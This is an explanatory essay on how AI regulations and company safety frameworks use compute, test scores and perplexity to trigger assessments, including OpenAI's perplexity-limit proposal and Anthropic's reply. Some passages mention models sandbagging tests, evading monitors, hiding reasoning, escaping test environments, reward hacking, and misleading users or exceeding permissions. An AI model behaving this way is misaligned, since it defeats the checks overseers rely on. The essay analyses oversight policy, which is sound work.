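Most rules for advanced AI work in two stages. The developer first takes an easy measurement, and a result above a set threshold triggers new duties or a fuller assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, when to test for them and how the results affect decisions. The funder Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments depend on accurate evaluations.

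### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A standard approximation, which Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces it divides text into. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶.

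Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

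California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

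California's compute threshold triggers disclosure requirements but doesn't require any particular test. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a flexible framework that companies fill in as they establish best practices. SB 53 also doesn't give regulators the Commission's power to designate smaller models, so models below California's threshold are not covered.

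Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. It is fairly hard to hide, since 10²⁶ operations require many chips and a lot of electricity. Across generations of models, more compute has usually meant more capability.

### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, which is below California's threshold, and 7.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the EU's too.

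California's threshold may already be too high. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If those totals include all later training, these models are not frontier models under SB 53. A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, so Anthropic could still have to maintain a risk framework. But the law requires developers to publish a report before release only for frontier models. Anthropic publishes test results for its models anyway, but a less careful developer with an equally efficient model would not have to.

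In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to reason and use tools. SB 53's threshold includes the compute for later fine-tuning and modifications, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. But it counts every operation equally, and an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pretraining. A finished model can also give much better answers when it reasons for longer, but the threshold doesn't account for this.

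Compute is still a reasonable trigger for paperwork, because if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only writes some unnecessary reports. Using compute to exempt models requires evidence that few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure makes that hard to believe for a threshold of 10²⁶.

### Quick tests and full assessments at three developers

Companies can test their own models, so their frameworks rely more on capability than on compute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

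The framework distinguishes *scalable evaluations* from *deep dives*. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with indicator thresholds, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached one of the levels. OpenAI can run these tests often enough to keep up with frequent updates. Deep dives are slower and may involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI also uses them to check that the automated tests measure what it intends.

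An internal safety group reviews the results and may conclude that the model has reached a level, ask for a deep dive, or decide that the automated results are sufficient. A low score can therefore clear a model without a deep dive, even if the model was sandbagging. The 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for it.

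Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an explicit rule for clearing models. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it improved on automated tests by as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Otherwise, it needed no further testing. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on a fixed schedule, with risk reports published every three to six months. A misleading test score is less likely to delay a scheduled report.

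Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" tests. Each test has an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach that level between two rounds of testing. Suppose a score of 80 would be dangerous and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. The alert threshold should then be 65. If models begin to gain up to 30 points between rounds and the threshold stays at 65, a model that scores 64 could reach 94 before the next round.

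Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation in which METR had deep access to Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate is right, a six-month gap between assessments now allows about as much progress as a year did then.

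Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. But METR's estimate is so wide, even after an investigation that took months, that people could dispute whether any threshold near a doubling had been crossed. A company should therefore decide in advance whether a threshold counts as crossed when its best estimate exceeds it or when only the upper end of the interval does. Using the upper end is safer for a trigger that leads to more scrutiny.

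### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens, the *log-perplexity* is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum covers all the tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or just loss. Perplexity is e to the power of L. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

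Pachocki gives these figures, here converted on the usual assumption of natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
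| Next range to watch | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code as the test text and keeps it out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledges that the snapshot is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data those models learned from.

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and that later methods mostly draw them out. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, but perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can be used across many generations of models. It also works no matter how much of the research AI does. This matters to Pachocki because AI could produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers improve their ability to monitor the models.

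Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as having a new method to replace reading models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

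Perplexity avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, because it doesn't change when a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

The figures are hard to compare between companies, which train and test on different data. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring *bits per byte* instead:

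bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

This gives 0.29 for both models. Companies would still need a common test text, which at least partners can share. Zvi reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the results are directly comparable.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says the earlier ones weren't predictable either. The mathematical results began at about 0.76, but Zvi points out this doesn't establish a causal link, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

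The measure also leaves out progress made after pretraining. A model becomes much more capable when it writes out its reasoning, but this doesn't reduce its perplexity. Zvi observes that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the company's models improved enormously.

The last difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the minimum is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss, nearly twice the 21% that OpenAI removed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the minimum is 0.30, the same two steps remove 13% and 12%. The same numerical limit could therefore permit an ordinary improvement or a very large one.

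### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but its height can't be compared with that of OpenAI's curve because each company uses its own data and units.

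The main objection is that loss fails to reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

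A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons are limited because the four OpenAI models span only about an eighth of the distance between GPT-3.5 and the recent model at 0.76, and any measure looks worse among cases it rates nearly equal. Loss may still separate generations. The index isn't neutral either, since most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on that organisation and its index. But the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3, at essentially constant loss, is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

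Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, so a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't reliably show that it isn't. Screening models with a perplexity limit would rarely flag a weak one, but it would miss strong models that got their abilities from later training.

The limit would also create bad incentives. Citing Goodhart's law, Kaplan warns that developers could easily game the figure. They might also train smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals.

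Kaplan partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring. More capable base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still thinks that developers can track specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if they strengthen the monitoring models in proportion.

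Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability index that covers the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors inside the companies would verify the results. Developers would also wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to build its successor. These measures would catch a model like o3, but they take more work than measuring loss, and most are available only after training. Loss is available earlier, so developers could still use it to decide when to prepare the other tests. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest.

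### How well loss predicts later performance

Patel and colleagues tested whether a model's loss predicts what it can do. They measured the loss of 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on ordinary web text. The average rank correlation between loss and accuracy on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge was only 0.36.

The researchers then tried a more relevant text, worked solutions to benchmark problems. They recorded how well each model predicted the solutions token by token, for example whether the next token was among its five most likely guesses. They combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 indicators. A formula that combined the indicators reached an average correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that hadn't been used to fit it. The method takes very little compute because the models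 don't have to write any answers.

The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the final evaluation included models that were also used to fit the formula. With 18 models, a single correlation of 0.36 would have a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.71, and one of 0.81 from about 0.55 to 0.93. The study also measured the loss of finished reasoning models on web text, whereas Pachocki proposes measuring base models before later training. The results therefore don't directly refute the proposal, but they suggest that the choice of test text matters a great deal. A model's loss on OpenAI's own code may predict its programming ability well but be a poor predictor of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

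A second experiment is closer to Pachocki's use because it followed one model through pretraining. Patel and colleagues used results from the first 80,000 steps to forecast the model's accuracy on ten easier benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error, in percentage points | Error on HellaSwag | Error on ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
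| Predicting worked solutions | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| Compute | 5.5 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

On average, loss predicted benchmark results no better than compute did, and its errors varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, all the curves fitted the early results well, with an R² above 0.9, but the loss curve's predictions of later results were off by more than nine points. The experiment covers one model with 7 billion parameters, and none of the paper's experiments tested agents. An average error of six points is tolerable for planning a training run, but it does not justify assuming that a dangerous ability will stay absent until loss reaches a particular figure.

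### When a low result clears a model

The rules differ most in what they allow after a low result:

| Rule | Cheap measure | After a high result | After a low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluation and other duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | No such duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | Disclosure and incident reports | Outside the definition of a frontier model |
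| OpenAI's framework | Automated tests | A deep dive or safeguards | Can clear the model without a deep dive |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Automated tests and elapsed time | Comprehensive assessment | No further testing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Mainly the calendar | A risk report when due | A report is still due |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Early warning tests | Further assessment and a response plan | Cleared until the next round |
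| Perplexity proposal | Log-perplexity and other measurements | A halt until monitoring improves | Development continues |

All the measures in the table are probably good enough to trigger further assessment of a model. An unnecessary halt in development is a much worse mistake than an unnecessary assessment, so using perplexity to trigger a halt, as Pachocki proposes, would require better evidence.

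Clearing models because they fall below a threshold is harder to justify, since none of these rules require random checks of those models. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which helps, but it first needs a reason to suspect one.

California may soon strengthen its second stage. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed mandatory testing by independent auditors. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), and the state could cap that amount (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). None of this is law yet, and legislators return on 7 December.

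Compute for automated research would be a more specific trigger than total training compute, because it targets the activity that worries Pachocki and Kaplan. But compute is still an input, so a company whose AI researchers became twice as efficient could do twice as much automated research under the same cap.

### Capability and safety

All these triggers measure what a model can do or what went into making it. This helps identify models that could cause great harm, but whether they do cause it also depends on their safeguards, their behaviour and who can use them. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

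Anthropic's own figures show that a more capable model can also be better behaved. Kaplan cites automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with more pretraining scored better. A compute or perplexity trigger would select Fable for assessment first, although Haiku had the worst score.

Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and Kaplan warns that greater awareness of tests complicates the result. Fable could also do far more damage than Haiku if it misbehaved, so it still makes sense to examine it first. But the examination has to include behaviour, because a model could stay below every compute and perplexity limit and still circumvent restrictions, mislead users, exceed its permissions and carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI tests for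 these behaviours separately.
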